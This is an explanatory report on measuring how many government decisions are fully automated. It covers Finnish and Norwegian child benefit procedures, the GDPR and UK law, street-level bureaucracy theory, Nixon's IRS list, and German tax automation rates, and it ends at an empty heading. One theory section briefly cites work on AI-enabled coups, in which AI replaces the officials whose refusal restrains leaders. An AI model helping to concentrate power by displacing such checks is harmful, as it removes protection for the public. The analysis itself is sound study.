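# How much government decision-making already runs without human involvement, and how to measure it

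## What counts as a decision made without human involvement

An administrative decision is a binding act by a public authority in an individual case, such as a tax notice, a benefit award or a permit. Authorities have long used computers to help prepare these decisions, and for some kinds of case software now does everything. It takes in the application, looks up facts in government registers, checks them against the legal conditions and sends out the result. A decision is fully automated if software issues it without any official examining the case before the decision takes effect. It is partly automated if software does some of the steps and an official does at least one before the decision takes effect.

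Some governments have tried to count fully automated decisions. The German tax administration calls its figure for income tax the *Autofallquote*, and an audit in Sweden counted automated decisions across agencies. Any such count depends heavily on how it defines human involvement and which decisions it includes.

### A child benefit application from start to finish

Child benefit suits automation because public registers already hold many of the relevant facts and the decision requires little judgment. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, began awarding it automatically on 29 October 2024. Kela's *Automatiskt beslut om beviljande av barnbidrag* (2024), the formal decision that introduced the procedure, describes how it works.

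A parent usually applies before the birth through Kela's online service. Only online applications can be decided automatically, so an official handles any application made on paper. The online application waits until the child is born, when the agency that keeps Finland's population register notifies Kela. That notice triggers the decision, and nobody at Kela needs to open the file to match the birth to the application.

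Nav (2024), the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, also lists child benefit among the benefits it may process automatically, and describes the matching stage in more detail. Its software collects data from the application and other sources, looks for other Nav benefits covering the same period, and checks whether any information is missing. If an applicant has promised to send documents later, the process pauses until they arrive.

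The software then checks the facts against eligibility rules that people wrote in advance, and works out whether the parent qualifies and for how long. This is the main point at which an official may become involved before the decision. Kela's rules include limits, and any case outside them always goes to a person. Nav leaves more to its software. When an applicant does not meet the conditions, the system sometimes refuses the application in whole or in part, and sometimes alerts a case worker instead.

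If the case stays within the limits, the software writes the notice and sends it by post, or only online if the parent has opted out of paper. The payment is based on the amount and dates in the decision. An agency might still have someone release the payments by hand, but the decision still counts as fully automated because it has already been made by then.

Kela staff later check a random sample of the automatic decisions manually, and a dissatisfied parent can appeal to the social security appeal board and then to the insurance court. Before the first application arrived, someone wrote the processing rules, staff tested the procedure against them, and the head of a development unit decided to put it into use. Their choices affect every award, but none of them examined any particular family's case.

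Straight-through processing is the usual name for handling a case by software alone, from application to decision. It produces a fully automated decision. If an official takes over a case partway through, the decision is partly automated.

### Online filing, partial automation, full automation and AI

An official can still read and decide an application that was filed online. The proportion of applications filed online is therefore no guide to the proportion that software decides, although online filing often makes straight-through processing possible, as it does at Kela.

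Partly automated decisions vary widely in how much of a case an official sees. Finland's patent and registration office (PRH) says its information system may prepare a draft, which an officer then verifies and finalises before making the decision. In Norway, Alsos and Strand report in *Digitalisering av saksbehandlerrollen i Nav* that case workers who used to follow a case from arrival to decision now resolve the particular points that the machines cannot handle. These case workers may see one disputed item in a case that software has otherwise completed, whereas the Finnish officer sees the whole draft.

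Agencies' own descriptions often do not distinguish between these arrangements. The Finnish Immigration Service's *Automated decision* explains that one application may involve both automated steps and steps by specialists. The Tax Administration states on *Automated decision-making*, a page of the Finnish business information system (YTJ), that it can make decisions "partially or completely by automation". That phrase covers anything from a pre-filled letter to a tax notice no official has seen, so it cannot be used to calculate the share of decisions made without human involvement.

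Automated decisions do not necessarily involve artificial intelligence. Most of the automation that governments have counted so far consists of rule-based systems, which apply conditions written by people. For example, a simple rule might award child benefit from the following month if the register shows a birth, the applicant is the child's guardian, and no one else receives the benefit for that child. A programmer can point to the line of code that produced any given refusal, which is not possible with a learned model because it derives its behaviour from patterns in past data. Given thousands of old applications and a record of which turned out to contain errors, such a model might score how likely a new application is to contain an error.

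Kela automates decisions only where the matter is indisputable and needs no case-by-case deliberation, and it rules out machine learning and statistical modelling for these decisions. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, also uses no learning AI in its automated decisions. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) that automated decision-making (ADM) need not involve AI. It adds that many uses of AI, such as summarising a meeting, involve no automated decision about anyone.

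AI and automation can also be combined in one case without a model deciding who is entitled to what. Many agencies use a risk filter, software that checks each case against risk rules and either lets it pass or sends it to an official. Finnish Customs similarly uses risk criteria and random checks to select some cases for manual handling. People may write a filter's criteria, or a model may learn them. If a learned filter lets an application through and fixed rules then award the benefit, the decision is fully automated and AI played a part in it, but only in choosing which applications an official would see. Such a case would be classified differently in a count of "AI decisions" than in a count of "automated decisions".

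### The fully automated share and how to move it

The basic measure is a fraction:

**Fully automated share = fully automated decisions ÷ all decisions of the same kind in the same period**

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the two terms. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 decisions in a month. Of these, 400 concern disability allowance, and officials make them without any automation. The other 600 concern child benefit. Software alone issues 300 of these, and staff later spot-check 30 of them. In another 180 cases, the software prepares the decision and an official clicks "approve" without opening the file. Officials properly examine the remaining 120.

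| What goes into the numerator | Decisions | Share of child benefit decisions (600) | Share of all the agency's decisions (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases no official touches, before or after the decision | 270 | 45% | 27% |
| Cases no official touches before the decision takes effect | 300 | 50% | 30% |
| The same, plus approvals by click without examination | 480 | 80% | 48% |

The same month's work yields anything from 27% to 80%, and no one has miscounted.

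A later spot check is a poor reason to remove a case from the numerator, because the family already has its decision by then, and 270 of the 300 families will never have a check. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, the ICO likewise says that ad hoc spot checks are not meaningful human involvement, since some decisions go unchecked, and that the involvement has to come before the organisation applies the decision to a person. A right to ask for a human review does not change the count either. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls such a review human intervention, which comes after a solely automated decision, whereas human involvement is part of making the decision.

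The 180 decisions that involved a click are harder to classify. An official acted before each one took effect, so they are partly automated by the definitions above. Yet the families concerned got no more human attention than those in the other 300 cases. For human involvement to count under the draft guidance, an official must be able to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. A token gesture does not qualify, so the ICO would very likely treat all 480 decisions as solely automated.

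In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions has used a medical matching tool for employment and support allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work. According to *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, a Computer Weekly opinion piece critical of the government, the department's position is that an agent reviews each case after the tool offers a match. In its own risk assessment, the department acknowledged that agents might simply accept the suggestion. A case log that records only an approval can't show how often that happens. The most useful count would list such approvals separately, so that readers could add them to the fully automated decisions or leave them out.

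Finnish law, as PRH summarises it, permits automated decision-making where an officer has already verified and approved the matters that need case-by-case consideration. An agency may properly label the resulting decision automated, but this report classes it as partly automated because an official examined part of the case before the decision took effect. A count of automated decisions based on the legal label could therefore be higher than one based on whether an official examined any part of the case.

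The choice of denominator matters as much. In the example, the agency would report 50% if it counted only processes with some automation and 30% if it counted everything it decides. The 50% measures how well the child benefit system runs, while the 30% comes closer to measuring how far officials have dropped out of the agency's work. Only the wider denominator is suited to tracking the spread of automation to new benefits. With the narrower one, when the agency first automates a small share of disability allowance decisions, all 400 enter the denominator at once, and the reported share may fall even though more decisions are automated.

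The denominator can also be narrower. If 500 of the 600 child benefit applications came in online, the software decided 60% of online applications. If 60 of the 600 decisions were refusals, and the software can only award, then it issued 56% of all awards and no refusals. Someone who mainly worries about wrongful refusals would look first at the software's share of refusals.

The words "of the same kind" in the formula also matter. Kela lists legally required adjustments to benefit rates among its automated decisions. Suppose the invented agency sends 1,000 families a new decision in January because parliament has raised the rate. The fully automated share of child benefit decisions rises from 50% to 81%, even though the agency handles new applications exactly as before. Mass adjustments like these need to be reported separately because they obscure the share for other decisions.

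### The legal category of solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as quoted in ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, lists three exceptions, for decisions based on a contract, a legal basis or the person's consent. Public authorities usually rely on the legal basis, which helps explain why countries such as Finland and Germany have written statutes for automated decisions. European data protection authorities have also tried to stop agencies from avoiding the rule by adding a token official. Under their guidelines, as summarized in IAPP's *WP29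 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a rubber-stamped decision still falls under Article 22, and oversight must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

The EU may loosen its rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving away from the current approach, which AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, describes as a general ban with listed exceptions. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the change, reports in its commentary *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states then dropped it.

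The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with full effect from 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Authorities may generally make significant decisions this way if they inform people, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can also define by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement. A future regulation could therefore change whether the 180 clicked decisions are legally solely automated, even if officials kept working in the same way. The Act sets a different test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is not entirely automated if a human merely has the opportunity to accept, reject or influence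 it.

The details are still unsettled. The ICO's consultation on its draft closed on 29 May 2026, with a final version due that summer. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicts that the statutory code of practice will not take effect until 2027. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

In its draft guidance, the ICO suggests that when a system merely applies a simple rule that a human has already set, the human made the decision. Its example is a business that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. It is unclear how far this idea extends, because the same guidance lists benefits and tax liabilities among the matters on which automated decisions have legal effects. But rule-based processing is most of what there is to count, and an agency that read this idea broadly could leave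 much of that processing out of a count of automated decisions. In Finland, by contrast, a child benefit award under fixed rules is an automated decision. The law requires every such notice to state this, so Kela has to be able to tell in each case whether software made the decision.

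## Theory: why automation may move control away from officials

The fully automated share has political meaning only if the officials whom software replaces were restraining someone. One argument for thinking so has three premises:

1. Officials who handle cases have discretion, meaning room to judge how a rule applies to a case, and they can use it to refuse or delay what their superiors want.
2. Automation takes these officials out of the case.
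3. The rule-setting authority, which is the person or body that can change the rules or code behind automated decisions, then needs fewer people's cooperation to change what the public gets.

If all three are true, a rising share suggests that control is passing into fewer hands.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that leaders have always depended on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, to carry out their orders, and that this dependence restrains leaders because those people may refuse. The paper is about advanced AI that could do these people's work, which is very different from the fixed rules that produce a child benefit notice. It explains why losing officials' cooperation might matter, but studies of officials at work are needed to establish whether tax and benefit officials restrain anyone.

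### How officials resist

The classic account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980), describes police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Lipsky argues that public policy is in important ways made "in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers", because their many small decisions add up to what the agency does. Writing more rules doesn't necessarily reduce their discretion. Welfare departments had regulations so long and so often revised that staff could consistently follow only the basic ones, and had to choose when to apply the rest.

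Lipsky gives examples of officials who worked around rules they thought wrong. Under New York State's mandatory sentences for drug dealers, an addict on methadone who occasionally sold a dose faced life imprisonment. A district attorney began charging such people with lesser offences with penalties he thought fair. Veterans' hospitals could not treat outpatients except those awaiting admission, and doctors seem to have used this exception for patients they never expected to admit. When the rules changed to allow outpatient care, the number of patients under the exception at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved straight to the new programme.

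Officials can do this partly because they are hard to replace. Civil service rules and unions make dismissal slow and costly, and managers depend on their staff to get results. Police officers who dislike a captain can stop making vice arrests, or enforce parking rules so strictly that the public complains. In New York City, managers looking for ways to shrink the welfare rolls decided against cutting application hours too drastically, partly because welfare workers might take applications in people's homes or on the street. This example is the closest to the argument because the managers gave up an option when they expected their staff to resist, and a search for open refusals would not find it.

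Lipsky's cases show that officials sometimes resist, but not how often. He also says that some public employees, such as officers who direct traffic or process gun permit applications, have little discretion. Routine work of this kind is easy to automate. An agency could therefore fully automate a large share of its decisions by removing officials who already had little power to resist.

### Street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracies

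Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, took up Lipsky's account at the point where computers enter it. They studied large agencies that process thousands of individual cases under a legal framework, and left open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. In their account, such agencies can pass through three stages:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
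|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Staff at the centre of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion in carrying them out |

Dutch student grants went through all three. Officials originally decided who was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave young women less because the women could sew their own clothes. The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step then required the department to standardise the step before it. For example, printing decisions from a template required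 fixed categories of decision, which in turn required a fixed set of facts about each student.

By the early 1980s, officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail. After that, staff typed in the students' forms, software made the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. After a reorganisation that began around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the typists' jobs began to disappear too.

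Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a Dutch speeding case could go from a police officer to a prosecutor and then to a judge, all of whom could consider the circumstances. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency sends out the fine without anyone there examining the case. An official considers the circumstances only if the driver appeals. The law fixes the amount for a given excess speed. Prosecutors could previously reduce a fine when a driver proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law removed that option.

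These histories make it harder to say that automation removes officials' discretion. In the student grants office, most of the discretion had gone by the early 1980s, while an official was still approving every decision. Those decisions were only partly automated, so the fully automated share would have been zero until it jumped after 1986, when little discretion was left. With traffic fines, much of the change came from the statute. Even an official working entirely by hand under the 1990 law could not have reduced the fine for a missing sign. Bovens and Zouridis think that automation and changes in the law reinforce each other, since law written as "if this, then that" is easier to program, and programming creates pressure for more law of that kind.

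The share also can't distinguish the two later stages, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy, from each other. The collection agency was already issuing fines without human intervention when Bovens and Zouridis called it a supreme example of a screen-level bureaucracy. Its later move towards the system level involved combining its computer systems and linking them to those of other agencies.

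### Who gains the discretion that officials lose

Someone has to decide what a vague legal term means before a programmer can turn it into code. Bovens and Zouridis argue that making these decisions gives system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts the kind of power case workers used to have, except that a single choice now affects every case. For instance, the designers of the student grants system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

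*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) revised the account using two more Dutch cases. Software made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014 and about 90% of decisions on the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. The software also determined which cases went to officials, mostly those that a risk rule had flagged or where the facts were not available in digital form, such as when a child was born abroad.

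The revision pays more attention to who changes the systems. At the traffic fines agency, a small group of developers works in a separate building and regularly proposes new applications and improvements. They have no formal authority to adopt these changes, but in practice they steer much of the development. Data analysts, a newer group, look for patterns that might show which tax returns deserve a check. Zouridis and colleagues note, however, that the formal structure of authority stays the same, and a minister or top manager still has to approve each new application or link between agencies. They call for more research on how managers and engineers deal with each other in practice.

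Automation may mean that whoever sets the rules needs fewer people's cooperation. A minister who wants different outcomes no longer has to persuade hundreds of case workers, but still needs people to write, test and install the new code, and they might refuse.

A hypothetical example makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a minister unlawfully orders an agency to stop paying a benefit to people from one town. Let *a* be the fully automated share of decisions on that benefit, *r* the proportion of manually handled cases in which the official would ignore the order, and *p* the probability that the people responsible for the code would block the change. If the town's applications are otherwise typical, the expected proportion of eligible applicants who still get the benefit is:

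**r(1 − a) + pa**

If officials decide every case and a quarter of cases escape the order, 25% of applicants are still paid. If software decides 90% of cases and nobody blocks the new code, the figure falls to 2.5%. If the programmers are certain to block it, 92.5% are paid. On average, automation weakens resistance only when *p*, the chance that the code is blocked, is smaller than *r*, the share of officials' cases that escape the order. Even when the two are equal, automation makes the outcome much closer to all or nothing, because one successful code change affects 90% of cases at once.

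Lipsky's examples suggest that *r* can be well above zero in some jobs. There is less evidence about *p*. Zouridis and colleagues show that engineers have considerable influence, but they describe no case in which engineers stopped something a minister wanted. It seems plausible that a small technical team or an outside contractor would be easier to replace than a large workforce with civil service protection. The argument depends on this, but it is still a guess about particular agencies.

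### The White House list of 1972

The best-known American example of a tax official refusing a political order comes from Richard Nixon's presidency. Nixon wanted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to go after his opponents and leave his friends alone. His first commissioner, Randolph Thrower, was already an obstacle. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974), compiled for the impeachment inquiry, Thrower threatened to resign in 1970 if the White House put one of its security aides in charge of an enforcement branch that would report directly to him. The White House dropped the idea. Thrower resigned in early 1971, after failing to get a meeting with Nixon to warn him about political influence on the agency. By then, Nixon had put in writing that he wanted Thrower gone, according to a history of the affair in Tax Notes.

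His successor, Johnnie Walters, got the job after the attorney general assured the White House that Walters would cooperate. On 11 September 1972, White House counsel John Dean handed Walters a list of people for the IRS to investigate. Government Executive's *Nixon Sought IRS as Weapon* (1997) says the list included staff and contributors of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election. The Herald, an Indiana newspaper, put the number of names at 575. Walters told Dean that acting on the list would be "disastrous", according to Time's *More Evidence*. He took the list to his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Dean kept pressing, but neither Walters nor Shultz ordered the audits. Walters locked the list in a safe and gave it to congressional investigators the following year.

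The Nixon Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting* records the White House's reaction four days after Dean delivered the list. Dean calls Walters a disappointment and says that apparently loyal appointees get "captured immediately by the Bureaucracy". Nixon says that Walters will be out after the election and that he will not have a Treasury secretary who disobeys the White House. He and his chief of staff discuss demanding resignations across the government. Walters left in April 1973, but his successor as commissioner, Donald Alexander, publicly promised to apply the tax laws without regard to politics. Nixon could replace people who refused, but this took months and his replacements kept refusing.

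The episode is good evidence that a leader's need for cooperation can restrain him. It is weaker evidence about automation, because the decision Walters refused to make was about whom to investigate. The article of impeachment on this subject, as quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, also concerned obtaining confidential tax information and causing audits and investigations. Routine assessment is different, since software that calculates tax from the figures on a return would have sent a McGovern donor the same bill as anyone else with those figures. Even if software had issued every routine assessment, the White House would still have needed someone to select the 575 people, and auditors to examine their finances.

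The relevant software would have been a risk filter, which picks out cases for officials to check. If one person could have quietly added names to the filter's criteria, the White House might have started its audits without asking Walters. Dean suggested something similar on the tape when he proposed expanding a general compliance programme that would catch many Democrats, apparently by chance. Auditors would find it harder to recognise and refuse a rule that looks neutral but mostly selects one party's supporters than a list of names. Such a rule would not change the share of assessments that are fully automated.

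Walters also ran the agency and was not a street-level bureaucrat. Zouridis and colleagues expect top managers to keep their formal powers when software takes over individual cases, so automation might have left his power unchanged. There are some signs of resistance among lower-level staff. In a 1971 paper, Dean complained that White House efforts in sensitive areas met with "resistance, delay and the threat of derogatory exposure", and he blamed the number of Democrats in the agency. But the documented refusal that stopped the audits came from the top.

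Other people at the IRS did cooperate. A White House aide testified that an assistant commissioner, Vernon Acree, gave him confidential tax information, including details of an audit of the evangelist Billy Graham. Dean says on the tape that Acree could get him whatever he needed without going through Walters, and regrets that Acree had been promoted out of the agency. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into intelligence agencies, heard that the IRS also had a Special Service Staff that investigated political activists until Alexander abolished it in 1973. A leader therefore needs more cooperation for some tasks than for others. One willing official was enough to obtain a file, but auditing hundreds of opponents required the agency's leadership to agree.

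### The case for fixed code

People who value the rule of law have reason to welcome automation, because officials who can resist bad orders can also resist good ones. In 1968, under pressure from the federal government, the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects racially by adopting a rule that applicants would be offered places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Lipsky describes how staff who wanted to protect their traditional clients, mainly elderly poor white people, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies while other files went missing. Project managers failed to report vacancies or showed unwanted applicants only the worst flats, and the plan failed. Software that allocated the flats would have made most of these tactics harder, though managers could still have failed to report vacancies.

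Bovens and Zouridis say that from this point of view the transformation deserves applause, because a case worker's personal biases can no longer affect a grant or a fine. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), which found that decisions were legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too much. If that holds generally, a partly automated office could be worse than a fully automated or fully manual one, because its officials would no longer judge cases for themselves.

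Fixed code can also constrain the people at the top. In the 1970s, congressional investigators looked into White House suggestions that the IRS go easy on seven of the president's friends. A conversation with one official can be enough to arrange a favour like that. In a system that applies the same published rules to everyone, somebody would have to write an exception into the code, where a colleague, an auditor or a court might find it. Changing the rules openly would change them for everyone in the same position, so it would be an inefficient way to reward a friend or punish an enemy.

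This protection depends on other people being able to read the rules and see when they change. In both of the Dutch systems Zouridis and colleagues describe, the rules were almost impossible to trace. The software was old, developers had added to it for years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Such a system may frustrate a new minister because nobody can change it quickly, but it would also be a poor record of what an earlier minister had done. Bovens and Zouridis propose that parliament review how agencies translate laws into software, that agencies publish their decision trees, and that people be able to ask a member of staff to assess their individual situation. Kela's formal decision on automatic child benefit awards partly meets these proposals by setting out the procedure publicly.

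Officials don't always lose their discretion when agencies adopt software. Zouridis and colleagues review a study of Dutch inspectors which found that information technology reduced their room for judgment, but that they behaved strategically to keep some of it. Jorna and Wagenaar found that officials still made choices at the operational level, and that these had become harder for managers to see. An official who can't change the result may still be able to change what goes into the system, for example by choosing how to record an applicant's circumstances. Officials lose this option when the data come directly from applicants or government registers. Zouridis and colleagues also describe software developers as having more discretion than they had in 2000, so the evidence points to gains as well as losses, often for different people.

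### What evidence would test the argument

All three premises are empirical, and they could hold in one agency but not another. To test whether case workers use their discretion to resist, a researcher could look at what happened after their superiors issued an unpopular instruction. If outcomes changed immediately in every office, there was little resistance for automation to remove. If they changed slowly, or barely changed in some offices, that would suggest resistance, provided that workload or confusion did not explain it. Planning documents like the one from New York City could show which options managers dropped because they expected trouble. Differences between officials deciding identical cases would be weaker evidence, because they show that officials have discretion but not that they use it against their superiors.

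The fully automated share is the most direct measure of whether automation has removed officials from cases. It needs to be read alongside the history of the rules, since the Dutch grants office lost most of its discretion before its share would have changed. The software took away little judgment if similar applicants were already getting the same result from every official several years before full automation, but a good deal if results varied until then and stopped varying afterwards. This is true whether officials had been using that judgment to help people or to favour some over others.

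The claim that the rule-setting authority needs fewer people is the hardest premise to test, and the political conclusion depends on it most. Testing it would require evidence from actual rule changes about who had to approve each one, who wrote and installed the code, how long it took, and whether anyone's objection stopped or altered it. Comparing each change with a similar one made when officials still handled the cases would show whether fewer people were needed. Officials' warnings about benefit systems that later failed are also relevant, especially where records show whether anyone with the power to change the system acted on them.

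## Official counts: Germany's fully automated income tax assessments

In 2024, German tax offices assessed 16.7% of income tax cases without any official looking at the return. The figure comes from *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), the federal government's answer to written questions from the Left Party. This rate, the *Autofallquote*, closely matches the fully automated share because its denominator is all income tax cases, including complicated returns and paper returns. Tax offices therefore can't inflate the rate by leaving out cases that are hard to automate.

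Auditors in several states have also examined the risk filter that decides which returns an official sees. Their work addresses whether the returns that pass the filter are correct, which the rate doesn't measure.

### The legal basis

In July 2016, an act to modernise taxation changed large parts of the Fiscal Code, Germany's law on tax procedure. Section 155(4) of the code now lets tax offices set a person's tax entirely automatically, using the taxpayer's statements and information the offices already hold, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case. One such reason is that the taxpayer has filled in the field for explaining anything the standard boxes don't cover.

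Section 88(5) lets tax offices use a risk filter, called a risk management system in the code, to find the cases that need an official. It also sets minimum conditions. The filter must select enough cases at random for officials to check in full. Officials must examine the cases it flags and be able to choose cases for a full check themselves. The administration must regularly review whether the filter works.

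The same act added rules for other authorities. The general rule, Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, is stricter than the tax rule. It allows a fully automated decision only where another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor any margin of judgment in applying the law. Section 31a of Social Code X, which covers social benefits, is closer to the tax rule because it requires only that there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must also consider facts an applicant reports that matter to the individual case, even if the automated procedure would not have picked them up. The wording of Section 31a would therefore let a benefit agency automate a decision that involves some discretion, which the general rule does not allow. In practice, a case that calls for judgment would usually be a reason to involve an official.

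Automated processing doesn't require taxpayers' consent. In Baden-Württemberg, they can read about it in the general data protection information on the tax offices' websites. Finland's rule is more useful to the person concerned because it requires the information to be on the notice itself.

### From return to notice

Most people file through ELSTER, the tax administration's online system. Tax office staff scan or type in paper returns. Taxpayers usually keep their receipts and send them only if the tax office asks, so the return consists mainly of figures they have entered. The software compares some of these figures with data from other sources, such as the wage statements that employers submit.

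The risk filter then looks for signs that the tax might come out too low. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, 2020), an audit by the state of Rhineland-Palatinate's court of auditors, gives as examples an item the taxpayer has never declared before and a figure very different from the previous year's. If the filter finds nothing worth checking, the software calculates the tax and issues the notice without any official reading the return.

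If the filter finds something, it flags the issue and sends the case to an official, who is generally supposed to deal only with what was flagged. For example, if an employee's salary matches her employer's statement but she claims rental losses for the first time, the official would look at the rental losses and leave the rest of the return to the software. The assessment is then partly automated and does not count toward the *Autofallquote* at all.

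The random selection sends cases to officials whether or not the filter has found a risk, and officials are supposed to check the whole return in these cases. Rhineland-Palatinate cut its quota from 3% to 2% of cases for returns covering 2018 onwards, in line with the other states. Its tax offices handle more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so the reduction removed about 13,000 full checks a year and left about 26,000.

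The states also sort cases into risk classes. In Rhineland-Palatinate, a taxpayer's past filing behaviour is one of the factors. Officials might therefore check one person's return more closely than another's, even if both declare the same figures and the software would calculate the same tax for both.

### Whether AI assesses the returns

In November 2025, Baden-Württemberg's finance minister, Danyal Bayaz, spoke at a university in Karlsruhe. According to Social Democrats in the state parliament, he said that AI systems were already processing 18% of income tax returns. The Social Democrats asked his ministry which AI software it used, who had made it and what legal basis it had.

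The 18% was the automated-case rate (*Autofallquote*) for 2025. The ministry said in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) that the automated processing of returns uses no AI. Tax office staff do use AI for research, managing internal knowledge, and summarising or translating public information.

Some academic writing on Germany also attributes the assessments to machine learning. The ministry's answer is better evidence, because the ministry is responsible for the system and was formally answering parliament's question on exactly this point. The answer also fits how the auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate describe the filter. They describe a program with risk rules that working groups of officials adjust, which makes it a rule-based system.

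The answer covers only one state, as of January 2026. The states share much of their tax software, so the others probably work the same way, but one of them could be testing a learned model in its filter, and the *Autofallquote* would not show it.

### The rate from 2016 to 2025

The federal government's answer covers 2022 to 2024. *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025), an answer from Berlin's finance department (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen) to a member of the city-state's parliament, gives a longer series for Berlin. Earlier figures for Baden-Württemberg come from the Oberfinanzdirektion Karlsruhe's *Leistungsbilanz 2023* (2024), the annual results of the state's tax offices.

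| Year | Germany | Berlin | Baden-Württemberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 4.4% | – |
| 2017 | – | 7.5% | – |
| 2018 | – | 11.0% | – |
| 2019 | – | 12.4% | – |
| 2020 | – | 14.8% | – |
| 2021 | – | 17.3% | – |
| 2022 | 12.9% | 20.2% | 12.6% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 21.4% | 12.9% |
| 2024 | 16.7% | 25.3% | – |
| 2025 | – | – | 18% |

Berlin's tax offices were already processing a few cases automatically in the year the modernisation act passed, and the share they process this way has risen every year since. Baden-Württemberg's share barely changed between 2022 and 2023 but was five percentage points higher by 2025. The national share rose by 1.4 points in 2023 and 2.4 points in 2024. Even at the 2024 pace, software would not handle half of all cases until the late 2030s.

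These rates are low by international standards. In the Dutch system that Zouridis and colleagues described, software made about 90% of decisions on tax returns, and Swedish auditors counted a much higher share across their country's agencies than Germany reports for tax. Some of the gap may come from differences in counting, because a German case no longer counts as fully automated once an official deals with a single flag.

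The number of cases gives a better idea of how much work has moved to software. The German government's *Leitungsfähigkeit der Finanz- und Steuerverwaltungen* (2024) reports that tax offices handled 31.6 million income tax cases in 2022 and 32.3 million in 2023. If the *Autofallquote* uses the same definition of a case, software alone handled about 4.1 million in 2022 and 4.6 million in 2023. Officials handled about 27.6 million in both years, so automation only offset the growth in cases. The government expected no further growth in cases in 2024. If it was right, officials handled roughly 770,000 fewer cases that year than in 2023.

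Tax offices have not cut many staff either. They had 97,603 full-time equivalent employees in 2022 and 96,901 in 2024, a fall of less than 1%, although these employees work on every kind of tax, not just income tax. The number of IT staff in the state tax administrations grew by 41%, from about 3,400 in 2015 to 4,785 in 2024. Bovens and Zouridis expected system designers to take over the central place in agencies like these, but there are still about 20 tax office employees for each member of the IT staff.

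### What moves the rate besides software

The rate can also change because the taxpayers change. In 2024, Berlin's tax office for Marzahn-Hellersdorf processed 32.9% of its income tax cases automatically, and the one for Zehlendorf processed 19.8%. Software can hardly explain the difference, because Berlin introduces new software in all its tax offices at about the same time. People in Zehlendorf, one of the city's wealthier districts, probably more often have rental or business income that the filter flags. Berlin International, a tax office that first appears in the 2024 figures, processed 0.3% of its cases automatically.

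Something similar may be happening nationally. The government attributes the growth in cases partly to more people in regular employment and partly to more pensioners having their income assessed. Many of these people probably have simple returns because an employer or pension fund has already reported their income. If so, the national rate would rise somewhat even if the filter stayed the same.

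For example, suppose software handles 30 of 100 simple returns on its own and 5 of 100 complicated ones, a rate of 17.5%. If another 50 simple returns arrive and software handles 15 of them, the rate rises to 20%, though each kind of return is as likely to pass the filter as before. Separate rates for each kind of taxpayer would reveal this.

Officials in Berlin could not say how much any particular cause contributes to the rate. The finance department told the member of parliament that it does not measure how individual changes in the law affect automation. The federal government cannot separate the causes either, because the states send it annual statistics without the reasons for changes, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2023* (2024).

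The federal government does not publish each state's automation rate. The constitution makes the states responsible for administering income tax, and they share their statistics with the finance ministry voluntarily, on condition that it publishes only national totals unless they consent to the release of state figures. Each state can publish its own figures, as Berlin and Baden-Württemberg have done in answers to parliamentary questions or in annual reports. To find out whether the national increase was happening everywhere, someone would have to ask all 16 states and check that they counted in the same way.

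### Why most electronic returns still reach an official

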